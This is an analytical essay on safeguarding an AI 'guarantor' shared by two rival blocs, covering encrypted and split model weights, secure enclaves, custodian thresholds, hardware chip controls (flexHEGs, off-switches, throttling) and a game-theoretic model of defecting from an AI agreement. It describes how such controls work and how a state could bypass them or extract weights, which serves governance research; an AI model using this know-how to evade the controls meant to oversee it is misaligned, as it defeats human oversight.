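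*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run language models or similar models on divided or encrypted numbers. The largest model that any of them ran with full protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024 and still unbroken in mid-2026. The largest public models have more than a trillion weights. The paper also extrapolates from published results to estimate what larger models would require for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

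| System and method | 70 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two servers and a dealer | 2 minutes, plus preparation | 6 minutes, plus preparation |
| PUMA: three servers with shares | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee: shares and encrypted computation | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS: encrypted computation, one query at a time | 4 hours | 23 hours |

Without protection, a model with 70 billion weights produces a token in tens of milliseconds. For a model of that size, the preparation for SIGMA involves about 1.4 terabytes of keys, which take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network.

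These estimates are probably optimistic for an AI guarantor. Most of the systems assume that participants may try to learn information they shouldn't have but will still follow the protocol. A might instead send false numbers, and protecting against that adds considerable overhead. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026), which applies Shamir's method to neural networks, leaves protection against cheating participants to future work.

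Whether B can accept such speeds depends on what the guarantor does. If it only settles disputes, a 500-token ruling at 27 minutes per token would take about nine days, which is quick for a court. But a guarantor that checks thousands of payments a day or runs a factory couldn't work at this speed.

Retraining on shares is even further from being practical. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) describes the overhead of doing it directly with language models as prohibitive. *PriFFT* (2025) reports much faster methods, which took 40 to 85 minutes to train BERT-base for one pass over about 67,000 short examples. But BERT-base has only about 110 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models. The custodians may therefore find that they can run a small guarantor on divided weights but have to assemble the weights to repair it.

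### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The chip first sends the custodians a signed statement, called an attestation, of what software the enclave is running. If they recognize the software as the approved guarantor, each sends their share of the key to the enclave, which assembles the key and decrypts the weights inside. A could then run the guarantor in its own data centre without seeing the weights.

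Models can run almost as fast with this protection as without it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with and without protection on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With well-configured software, protection reduced tokens per second by about 1–3%, though standard software could lose 30–40%. Training slowed by 10–13%, or 24% with a more compact number format.

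Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but researchers elsewhere have found similar results. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a loss of 4–8% on Nvidia's older H100 chip and calls enclaves the only practical way to protect a running language model currently. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable loss, although the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protected.

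The training result may not carry over to the largest models, which need many machines working together. Asad and Grunseid note that their setup blocks the fast direct connection between chips in different machines, and they did not measure how much this would slow training. They also assumed that the enclaves were secure. Researchers have broken secure hardware before, and it is hardest to protect from an owner with physical possession of the machine and a state's resources.

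With an enclave, B no longer has to trust A's engineers, but it must trust the chip's manufacturer, because the manufacturer vouches for the attestation. If the manufacturer is in A's territory, A may be able to order it to vouch for a false attestation.

### Giving each party part of the model

A and B could also divide the model itself, so that each holds some of the weights and neither can run it alone. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tests how much protection this gives. Neural networks are made of layers that run in sequence, and in the paper's example Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice passes an input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who completes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the information Alice needs to adjust her weights. A model split this way is almost as fast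 as an undivided one, but Bob might try to recreate Alice's layer by training a replacement.

Martic and colleagues measured how difficult that would be. They trained a model, replaced one part of it with random numbers and retrained it until it performed as well as before. They then divided the number of retraining steps by the number of steps in the original training. A result of 1 means Bob gains nothing from having the other layers, while a result near 0 means Alice has almost no protection. They assumed Bob had all the training data or, for models that learn by playing games, the games themselves.

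| Model and task | Part replaced | Share of original training needed |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, recognizing images | Any one of seven layers | 39–44% |
| ResNet-50, recognizing images | Any one of several parts | 34–36% |
| A3C, playing Atari games | Any one of six parts | 11–66% |
| Rainbow, playing Atari games | Any one of the first three layers | 70–71%, or 39–52% with recordings of the original model's play |
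| IMPALA, acting in 3D environments | Any one of five parts | 39–51% |

These are medians over several runs, using whichever retraining method worked better for each part. The size of the missing part made surprisingly little difference. In AlexNet, the first layer has about 35,000 of the model's 25.7 million weights and the largest layer replaced has 16.8 million, yet restoring either one took about 40% of the original training.

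A would often settle for less than full performance, and recovering partial performance took much less training. ResNet-50 regained 90% of its improvement from training in 2–15% of the steps the original model had taken to reach that level.

Even the figures for full performance may be too high. Martic and colleagues describe them as upper bounds because they tried only a few retraining methods. In the ResNet-50 experiments, they reduced the size of the adjustments to the weights after 20,000 rounds of retraining, a third of the length of the original training. Whichever part was missing, the models needed about 35% as much training as the original, so the timing of that reduction probably explains much of the result. A thief who reduced the adjustments sooner might have needed less retraining.

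For A, 40% is not much of a delay. If the original training took 100 days, A could complete its part of the model in 40. In the earlier example without a forfeit, A keeps to the bargain under a 40-day delay only if its outside option is below about 50.2, compared with 50 under no delay. Splitting the model would protect B better if A lacked the training data, or if B held most of the layers instead of one, which these experiments did not test.

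### What researchers have tried since

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed model splitting as an open problem, with relatively little work on it after 2018. Some of the most useful evidence comes from engineers with other aims, such as keeping a training run going after a computer fails or making models smaller.

*All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies how to recover when a machine fails during training and a whole group of layers is lost. The method replaces the missing group with a weighted average of the groups before and after it, then continues training. This works because neighbouring layers in a language model do partly the same job. With models of 124 million to 1.5 billion weights and moderate failure rates, it was faster than restoring a backup. It does not work for the first and last groups unless their neighbours were trained beforehand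 to imitate them. B would therefore do better to hold the beginning or end of the model than the middle.

Finished models can also recover after losing layers. In *No Free Swap* (2026), 200 short steps of additional training repaired 60% of the damage from removing one of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, and 48% of the damage from removing three. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) replaces a group of missing layers with a single simple calculation, without further training. But researchers trying to make models smaller look for layers that a model can do without, while B would try to hold the layers that matter most.

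*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a method that finds a small set of weights to which the model is especially sensitive and alters them so that the model is useless to anyone without the original values. But retraining a disabled model can take little compute, as the small first layer of AlexNet shows.

The most ambitious attempt so far is *Unextractable Protocol Models*, by Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) at the company Pluralis Research. They want many strangers to be able to train and run a model together without any of them obtaining all of it. A participant could try to collect the whole model by leaving and rejoining repeatedly, receiving a different part each time. To prevent this, they regularly change the parts, much as shares are changed in secret sharing, so that parts collected at different times don't work together. Suppose one part of a model multiplies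 its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 30. If the first changes to 12 and the second to 2.5, they still multiply by 30, but the old first part and the new second part multiply by only 15. Long and colleagues make these changes with large random matrices, which they discard afterwards.

A change every 30 seconds slowed a model of a billion weights by about 3%. Combining layers taken at different times produced a model that performed as badly as an untrained one, and bringing it to a modest standard took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train a new model to that standard. This is better than most of the 2018 results but falls short of the aim in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which was to make extracting a model cost more than training it from scratch.

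Their defence also assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker has more than a small fraction of the computing power involved. These assumptions don't fit A, since a strong principal might have most of that power. They ran their tests on a single machine, so the results don't show how the method performs across a real network.

For now, B's best option is probably to encrypt the weights, divide the key and run the model in enclaves. Splitting the model could add some protection if an enclave fails, but not enough to rely on by itself.

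### If the guarantor is wrong

An objection is that making a guarantor hard to corrupt also makes its mistakes hard to fix. Suppose a mistake in its training leads it to pay A 55 a year and B 45. B asks for a repair, but A controls two of the five custodians and refuses, so the rule meant to protect the equal split blocks the repair. Even if the mistake cost both of them money, A could delay the repair until B gave A something in return.

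Long and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their method. If nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect or disable them either, which prevents some safety tests and could help people run harmful services that no authority can shut down. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor how the model behaves, but monitoring only helps if somebody can act on the results.

A and B could reduce the problem by setting different thresholds for different decisions. Pausing the guarantor could have the lowest threshold, repairing it a higher one, and changing its mandate (the terms it upholds) the highest.

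| Decision | Threshold | What A can do with two custodians |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the guarantor for 30 days | 2 of 5 | Stop it alone |
| Repair it under the same mandate | 3 of 5 | Approve a repair with one more custodian, but not block one alone |
| Change the mandate | 5 of 5 | Block any change |

A alone could no longer block the correction of the payments. Both blocs can still agree on a different split later, provided every custodian consents.

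However, it is difficult to tell a repair from a change of mandate. Both alter the same weights, and nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to see everything a change will do. A might propose training data about invoices that also makes the guarantor more likely to favour A when the accounts are unclear. The custodians could require the new model to decide a large set of old cases as before, which would catch crude attempts but not a change that affects only cases they hadn't thought of. A needs only one other custodian to approve a change presented as a repair, whereas it needed two under the original rule.

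If A gets the project's income while the guarantor is stopped, two custodians are enough for A to leave the bargain. If nobody gets it, both blocs lose 50 a year, and A may be able to wait longer because it is richer. The parties could allow one 30-day stop a year and require four custodians to extend it. That would prevent A from using a safety measure to leave the bargain, but A could then also block an extension when the guarantor really is dangerous.

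They could also give the mandate an expiry date. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends this for controls built into AI chips, so that governments have to reconsider old rules as circumstances change. If an AI guarantor's mandate ends unless four custodians renew it, A can end the bargain on that date by having its two custodians refuse. If the mandate continues unless four custodians end it, B is safer, but a bad mandate could last indefinitely. An expiry date may still suit B if B expects to have caught up with A by then.

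Separate thresholds therefore work well for faults that nearly everyone recognizes, such as a guarantor that can't read an invoice. They don't help much when A and B disagree about whether there is a fault, because the outcome then depends on who controls the custodians.

### Custodians who depend on each other

Suppose each of the five custodians has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure from A. If they decide independently, as assumed so far, the chance that at least four give in is about 1 in 2,200. But suppose three of them rely on the same ally of A for their defence, so that if one gives in, all three do. A then needs only that group and one of the other two, and the chance rises to about 1 in 53. If four rely on that ally, the chance is 1 in 10, the same as with a single custodian.

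Custodians can be linked in less obvious ways. One court might have authority over several of them because their companies are headquartered in the same country. They might all buy signing equipment from one supplier, and then a single hidden flaw could expose every share. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that if one company or country owns the technology for controlling AI chips, it could recreate the inequalities of power that the controls were supposed to limit. Its remedies include requiring several parties to authorize any enforcement action and using open technical standards so that other manufacturers can build compatible equipment.

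B should therefore ask who could command, pay, supply or arrest each custodian, and treat any custodians that would give in together as one group. With a threshold of four out of five, no group should contain four custodians, or A could change the guarantor by pressuring that group alone. A could also block repairs by pressuring a group of two, so preventing that would require all five to be independent of one another. Few sets of five states or companies would meet that requirement.

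The custodians also have to stay independent of A as its power grows. One that was independent when the blocs signed the bargain may later need A's chips, market or army. B would then want to replace that custodian, but if a replacement also takes four signatures, A can block it by getting two custodians to refuse.

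## Chips that obey rules set by several states

Dividing control of the weights protects the guarantor, but A can still train another model on its own chips or run one it has bought. To prevent that, the parties need some control over the chips. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed addition to AI chips that would report what each chip is doing or stop it from breaking rules that several states have agreed on. Engineers have so far built only partial prototypes.

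*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which contains the model of two rival blocs mentioned earlier, discusses how states might use such chips. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering.

### A second processor in a sealed case

A flexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small, separate processor that monitors the AI chip and checks its work against the rules. The secure enclosure is a sealed case that protects both the processor and the chip from tampering.

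The guarantee processor needs reliable information about what the AI chip is doing. It could read the chip's memory, watch the traffic between chips or measure the chip's power use, which is hard to fake without altering the hardware. In the strongest design that Petrie and Aarne describe, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect or block it. They suggest adapting the network card that connects the chip to other machines, because data-centre owners can already replace this card with one from another manufacturer.

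A and B could use such chips to enforce rules like these:

- A chip runs a large model only if enough custodians have signed that model's fingerprint.
- A chip sends the guarantor's weights only to other approved chips.
- Chips do not take part in a training run above an agreed size unless the custodians have approved it.

The limit on sending weights makes it harder for A to copy the guarantor. The limit on training makes it harder to build a substitute, and the signature rule would stop A from running one it had bought. The guarantee processors on thousands of chips have to combine their counts to enforce the training limit, because otherwise A could split one large run into many small ones.

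A chip can check all of these rules from technical facts, but not a rule such as "do not use AI to cheat B". Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses, which is equally useful to the system's owner and to an attacker. The chip runs the same calculation in both cases. So the chips can control which models run, but A and B still need the guarantor to decide what is fair.

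The kind of agreement determines how strong the enclosure must be. In a verification agreement, the chips only report whether each side is complying, and the parties respond to breaches, so a tamper-evident case, which shows visible damage if anyone opens it, is enough. In a ruleset agreement, the chips enforce the rules, and A might open the cases without caring whether B finds out. The enclosure therefore has to disable the chip permanently before anyone can reach the guarantee processor. For example, the chip could derive a secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the case, so that cutting the case destroys the key.

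For decades, sealed cases have protected small processors that hold secret keys. Petrie and Aarne count four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the American FIPS-140 security standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although attackers broke an older IBM device. But an AI chip gives off a lot of heat, which makes it harder to seal, and nobody outside the industry knows how well these products would withstand an attack by a state.

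### Building a chip that both blocs trust

If A makes the chips, B will reasonably worry about hidden weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

One solution is to give each chip two guarantee processors, one designed and made by each bloc. The chip would lock if their outputs differed, so A would gain nothing from a secret weakness in its own processor. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another. Duplication roughly doubles the cost of security, from 5% to 10% of the chip's price in Aarne and Petrie's example. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if political leaders strongly supported the plan.

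However, as with custodians, this protection against cheating makes obstruction easier, because B could now sabotage A's chips by making its own processor disagree. A third processor and a two-out-of-three vote would prevent this, but A and B would need someone else to make the third one.

A cheaper option is for A and B to make the enclosures for each other's chips, which gives both a reason to build them well. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the guarantee processors, because a flaw that A deliberately built into B's processors might let A restrict B's chips.

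The parties also have to watch the factories. Among other checks, Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart or testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If A slips in 1,000 altered chips, this catches at least one of them 63% of the time. The chance is over 99% with 5,000 altered chips, but only about 10% with 100. Random testing is therefore a good defence against secretly training a large model, which takes many chips, but a poor one against stealing a model, which Aarne and Petrie note may require only one compromised device.

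*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) similarly distinguishes attacks that scale from attacks that don't. A state's laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be far too expensive. A weakness inserted at the factory is more dangerous because it spreads to every chip in a production run. Ansari concludes that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections. That standard makes sense for limits on training, but it doesn't protect the guarantor's weights, because discovering the tampering doesn't recover a stolen copy.

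### How several states would change the rules

The rules can't stay fixed, because engineers will find mistakes in them and AI will change. Aarne and Petrie propose a basic scheme for updating them:

1. The parties choose a set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, and the manufacturer builds the approvers' public keys into every guarantee processor.
2. A chip accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them.
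3. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months. A chip that has not received a new version by then locks down.
4. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

The rules expire so that no one can avoid a new version by declining to install it. Early versions might last only a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly. Chips would also block any return to an older version. Otherwise, A could install the new rules, prove to B that it had done so and then go back to the old ones.

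Every approver has a veto, so neither A nor B can loosen or tighten the rules unless the other agrees. The rules will therefore only be as strict as the least cautious approver wants. Adding approvers makes abuse harder, but it also slows agreement and probably brings in somebody even less cautious. Small states could share one approver, which would give them a reason to join.

The main alternative is k-of-n voting, which works like the custodians' threshold except that states may have different numbers of votes. No single state can then block a necessary change, but the others can unite against one state. For instance, they could slow down a type of chip that mainly A uses. A state needs n − k + 1 votes to prevent this. (Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few.) If new rules need seven votes out of ten, a state needs four to block them, because with three it would leave the others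 the seven they need. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to protect themselves, which would give each of them a veto again.

They add that states might accept majority rule if none of them knew who would end up in the minority. B would therefore do best to negotiate the voting rules early, before A expects to be much stronger than everyone else and can guess that the others will unite against it.

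### When the talks fail

Suppose the approvers are A, B and a third bloc, C, and they can't agree on new rules before the current ones expire on 31 March. What happens next depends on how many of them must sign an extension.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can cause a lockdown by refusing | Who can keep the old rules going |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | Only all three together | Any one bloc |
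| Two of three | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| Three of three | Any one bloc | Only all three together |

If all three must sign, A could refuse to sign unless it receives, for example, 60% of the project's income. Refusing would normally lock down A's own chips too. But if A had secretly found a way around the controls, its refusal would disable only the others' chips. Aarne and Petrie consider this case especially dangerous.

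If one signature is enough, A can't coerce the others by withholding its own, but it can cheat by approving stricter rules in public while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for use in a hidden data centre. The chips there couldn't detect that newer rules existed. If two signatures are required, A needs a partner either to coerce or to cheat, but B and C could also join forces against A.

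The chips could report which version they are running, though A might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and would not sign two sets of rules for the same period. They leave the details to future research.

Lockdown would matter less if the chips could fall back on a second set of rules, which Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset and compare to a bill of rights. These rules would be stricter than the normal ones but would always permit some computing. Small groups of chips could run anything, and any work the approvers had once declared safe could stay permitted permanently.

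The guarantor could be on that permanent list. If the talks failed, large new training runs would stop but the guarantor would keep dividing the income, so A could no longer threaten to shut it down by refusing to sign. However, the permanent approval would still apply if the guarantor later turned out to be faulty. Aarne and Petrie also expect a baseline to be too difficult for the earliest flexHEGs.

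Some people might even want each approver to be able to stop everything, because they think nobody should develop powerful AI without the consent of everyone it affects. Aarne and Petrie think such a veto would be more workable if it applied only to chips used for AI research. Chips that run finished models in critical systems would fall back on the baseline.

The parties could also let the rules become looser but never stricter. Designers can easily arrange this by leaving out forced updates, since owners will then install only the versions that give them more freedom. This arrangement would protect both blocs from abusive new rules, but B could never close a gap that A had found.

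### Switching chips off or slowing them down

The rules described so far apply equally to everyone's chips. Some designs instead let an outside authority restrict particular chips, so B could respond to a breach without sending soldiers or inspectors.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of tiny security blocks into every AI chip. Each block performs a small but essential task, such as adding numbers, and works only while it has an allowance left. The allowance is zero when the chip starts. To raise it, the block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends this number to the authority, which returns a signed licence for it. Each operation then uses up a little of the allowance. A can't reuse an old licence, because the block generates a different number each time.

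The chip stops working by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building. The blocks would take up very little space, since each has fewer than 40,000 transistors and 10,000 of them would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. To bypass the controls on one chip, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

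Several states could hold the signing key jointly, using the threshold signatures described earlier. If every licence required B's signature, B could punish a breach by withholding it. But the manufacturer wires the matching public key permanently into the chip, so the parties can't switch to a new key when a custodian comes under A's influence. They would have to give new custodians fresh shares of the old key, which fails if enough former custodians have kept their old shares to sign together.

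The design is meant mainly to stop a secret, non-state project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case, but B has to worry about that case. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors would leave enough room for defences against attacks that disturb a circuit's voltage or measure its power use.

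Switching off all of A's chips might be too harsh for a small breach. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to slow a chip down by limiting its access to the fast memory close to its processing units. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, the most effective limits slowed language models by up to 80%, and most other kinds of work slowed much less. The method is meant to stop a misbehaving AI or a malicious user, and it assumes that nobody can alter the chip itself. Between two blocs, it would allow a penalty proportional to the breach. A might accept that more readily than an off-switch, because a false accusation would do it less harm.

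### How ready the technology is

Ansari reviewed published proposals for controlling AI hardware, sorted them into 20 mechanisms and rated how close each is to use. These are some of the ratings from April 2026:

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Deployable now |
| Estimating a chip's location from signal delays | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
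| Counting computations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG reports about training | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development |
| Disabling chips remotely | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

The mechanisms A and B would most want are among the least ready. Threshold signatures work well, as the previous section showed, but nobody has built a system that connects them to a large training run. Its designers would have to decide, among other things, what happens when a party doesn't respond. Remote disabling has a low rating partly because many states would refuse to let foreigners switch off their chips.

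The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more pessimistic one. But the published timelines are also long. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop controls on the chip, followed by about four years to deploy them widely. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add a flexHEG to all leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

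Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready by 2027, in time for the huge data centres planned up to 2030. Only the weaker versions could come close to that date. Engineers could attach a guarantee processor to existing chips, but an attacker would find it easier to detach. Changing the built-in software of existing chips would be faster still, but it would rely on whatever physical protection the chips already have.

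### Old chips and new factories

The rules apply only to chips with the controls built in, so A can avoid them by using older chips or making new ones without the controls.

Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing AI chips. They expect most of these chips to be fairly easy to find, because a few large companies own the majority and keep them in a limited number of data centres. The parties could then add controls to some and inspect the rest. But a government could order companies to falsify their records, and the census could never rule out secret data centres.

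Old chips may also favour the stronger side. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the United States' share of the computing power in the world's AI clusters at about three-quarters in 2025, and China's at about 15%. If A started with a similar lead, it would have by far the most uncontrolled chips during the years before the controls took hold.

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming graphics cards, even though some are nearly as powerful as data-centre chips. They think a large stockpile would be hard to hide, and a small one could only run or adjust a model that somebody else had trained. This makes protecting the weights even more important for B, because a few thousand leftover chips may be all A needs if it already has a copy of the guarantor, though they may not help it much if it has to train a substitute from scratch.

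Even a perfect census would not cover future chips. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state with its own chip industry could leave a ruleset agreement by making chips without the controls. Signatures cannot prevent this, because the rules constrain the chips and not the factories that make them. Aarne and Petrie argue that the departure would be gradual, giving other states a chance to react.

Suppose A owns 100 units of controlled computing power and its factories add 25 units a year. If A leaves the controls out of all new chips, a fifth of its computing power is uncontrolled after one year and half after four. If A needs 50 uncontrolled units to train a substitute, it has to wait two years. Until then, most of its computing power still depends on the controlled chips, so B could do a lot of harm by withholding licences. But this leverage shrinks every year, and B can use it only if B notices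 that the factories are making chips without the controls.

A would need even longer if it couldn't make chips alone. Aarne and Petrie observe that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and they suggest that states could deliberately keep the supply chain divided between countries. A would then have to persuade other countries to help it break the agreement, or find its own replacement for what they supply.

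Ansari regards this division as temporary. As of 2023, only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States made the most advanced processors, and China was investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up innovation in the rival country. If A dislikes depending on foreign factories, the division gives it a reason to build its own. A may have built them before the hardware controls are ready, since those could take up to eight years to develop and deploy.

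### When a bloc would restart the race

Time to react helps B only if A expects the reaction to make leaving a bad choice. Aarne and Petrie try to capture this choice in a simple model of two blocs that have agreed to develop AI carefully. Either can secretly break the agreement and get a head start. When the other finds out, it abandons the agreement too, and they race until one of them wins or a catastrophe ruins both. The agreement is stable if

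U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) · P(W|D) < 1

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with a value of 1 for keeping the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a great war or humans losing control of AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first side to defect wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0, so the left side is the value a bloc can expect from defecting first. The 1 on the right is the value it gets by staying.

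In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 10%, so the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. The 10% is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

| First defector's chance of winning | Value of defecting if P(doom) is 0.1 | Value of defecting if P(doom) is 0.2 |
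|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.08 |

If A is strong enough to have an 80% chance of winning, defecting is worth 1.08 and the agreement fails. If A thinks the probability of catastrophe is 20%, twice the figure in Aarne and Petrie's main example, defecting is worth only 0.96 and A stays. Aarne and Petrie say that a side with an 80% chance might still join an agreement under plausible assumptions, which is true at 20% but not with the figures in their main example. A's choice depends on how much risk its leaders see, and B may not be able to change their minds about that.

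B could also make the agreement more attractive to A by offering concessions, which Aarne and Petrie mention as an option for the weaker side. If concessions made the agreement worth 1.1 to A, it would again be better for A than defecting, which is worth 1.08.

The report misstates how much danger is enough to deter any bloc, however strong, from defecting. It gives the threshold as P(doom) > 1/U(W). But if the defector is certain to win, P(W|D) is 1, and the inequality becomes P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). The two are equal only if U(W) is 2. If winning is worth 1.5, a risk above one-third is enough, whereas the printed formula requires two-thirds. The mistake is more serious for a more ambitious bloc, because the printed formula understates the risk needed to deter it. If winning is worth 4, the printed threshold is 25%, but the correct one is 75%.

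The result depends heavily on U(W), the value of winning. U(W) would be near 1 for a state that is mostly content with what it has, and might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for one that values every extra resource equally. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. If U(W) is 2 and the risk stays at 10%, the agreement fails once the first defector's chance of winning exceeds 0.56.

They also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the agreement holds only up to a 0.68 chance of winning, down from 0.74. A bloc with a large lead can also give up some of that lead to reduce the risk. Suppose A has a 95% chance of winning a race with a 30% risk of catastrophe. Defecting is worth just under 1, the value of staying, so A stays. But if A can slow down enough to halve the risk to 15% and still have a 90% chance of winning,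 defecting is worth 1.15. The risk of catastrophe that deters two equal rivals may therefore not deter a party that is far ahead.

The model describes an AI race, so applying it to an AI guarantor is an inference. In the example of the shared project, A gets 70 outside the bargain instead of 50, which corresponds to a U(W) of 1.4. If A is sure that it can leave successfully, it stays only if it thinks leaving carries at least a 29% risk of losing everything. Unlike the earlier condition for staying, the model has no term for time, so a delay can affect the result only by changing A's chance of success or the risk of disaster.

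### Reports or enforced rules

Aarne and Petrie expect verification agreements to be more stable than ruleset agreements, even though a ruleset agreement looks stronger because its chips stop a breach instead of only reporting it.

They argue that a breach helps A more under a ruleset agreement than under a verification agreement. Under a verification agreement, B can respond as soon as it detects the breach, so A's head start is short. Under a ruleset agreement, A might spend years secretly learning how to bypass the controls. When it succeeds, B's chips are still bound by the controls, and B has to find its own way to bypass them while A builds up its lead. If this raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8, the value of defecting in the main example rises from 0.81 to 1.08.

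The worst case is a flaw that lets A unlock huge numbers of chips at once. A could then refuse to sign the update that fixes it. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make some major states reject a ruleset agreement.

Under a verification agreement, A can claim that some of its chips have gone missing and use them in a secret data centre. Operating licences would help, because the parties could refuse to renew the licence of any missing chip. Another danger is that both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a reckless race can begin immediately if the agreement collapses. In the model, the prospect of this race makes the agreement more stable, because a party that breaks it has more to lose, but it also makes a collapse worse if one happens anyway.

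Aarne and Petrie think a ruleset agreement would be more stable than one that relies on reports if even a brief breach could be decisive. If A could gain an unbeatable advantage in a few hours of forbidden computing, a report would reach B too late, but enforced rules might prevent the attempt. In April 2025, they did not find this scenario particularly plausible, provided that the chips reported almost immediately.

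Their preference for verification also depends on the two sides being fairly equal. If two roughly equal sides abandon an agreement at the same time, each has about an even chance of winning. But if A has four times as many chips as B, an immediate warning only lets B enter a race it will probably lose. B may then be better off with a ruleset agreement that keeps most of A's chips under control until A can replace them.

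For B, the choice therefore depends on how A is most likely to leave the agreement. If A would have to make new chips, enforced rules give B years to respond. If A can find a flaw in the existing chips, the rules hold B back while A goes ahead. Letting the rules expire doesn't help, because B's chips then lock down. The parties could agree in advance that two of three approvers may release everyone's chips after a proven breach, but A would then need only one partner to invent a breach and end the agreement.

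## Keeping weights and chips in several jurisdictions

If the chips or weights are in A's own territory, A has more time to get past the chips' controls or copy the weights. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares a data centre under foreign control to an embassy, which a country can defend on another country's soil. But the host can always take the building by force, and the paper argues that any agreement has to take this into account. Even without force, the host can decide which people and equipment enter and can monitor the signals that come out.

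A and B could spread the guarantor across borders in three main ways. Each bloc could run a full copy, the two could keep one copy and split its key between them, or each could host some of the other's chips.

| Arrangement | What A gains by seizing what is on its soil | What B keeps | If a fire destroys one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy in each bloc | A working guarantor that A can retrain | Its own working copy | The other copy carries on |
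| One copy with a divided key | Encrypted weights and one share of the key | Its own share | The guarantor stops unless a backup and enough shares survive |
| Each bloc hosts some of the other's chips | B's hosted chips, if they still work | A's hosted chips, if they still work | The owner loses computing power and the host loses its hold over the owner |

If each bloc has a full copy, A can't shut down the guarantor by seizing one copy. A could retrain its copy and claim it is the real guarantor, but B and C could compare the fingerprints and see that only B's copy matches the version the custodians signed. The money is harder to protect. If either copy can release the project's income, A's altered copy can pay everything to A. If both must approve each payment, A can stop all payments by switching its copy off. A third copy in C's territory would help, because any two matching copies could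 then release the money.

With a divided key, A learns nothing from its own share. But if there are only two shares and both are needed to run the guarantor, A can end the bargain by withholding its share. If C holds a third share and any two are enough, B and C can restart the guarantor from a backup. They can store backups in many places, as long as these stay encrypted. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre that encrypts every outgoing file with keys from both sides, so neither side can read a copy without the other. Dividing the model's layers instead of its key would protect B much less, as the earlier experiments showed.

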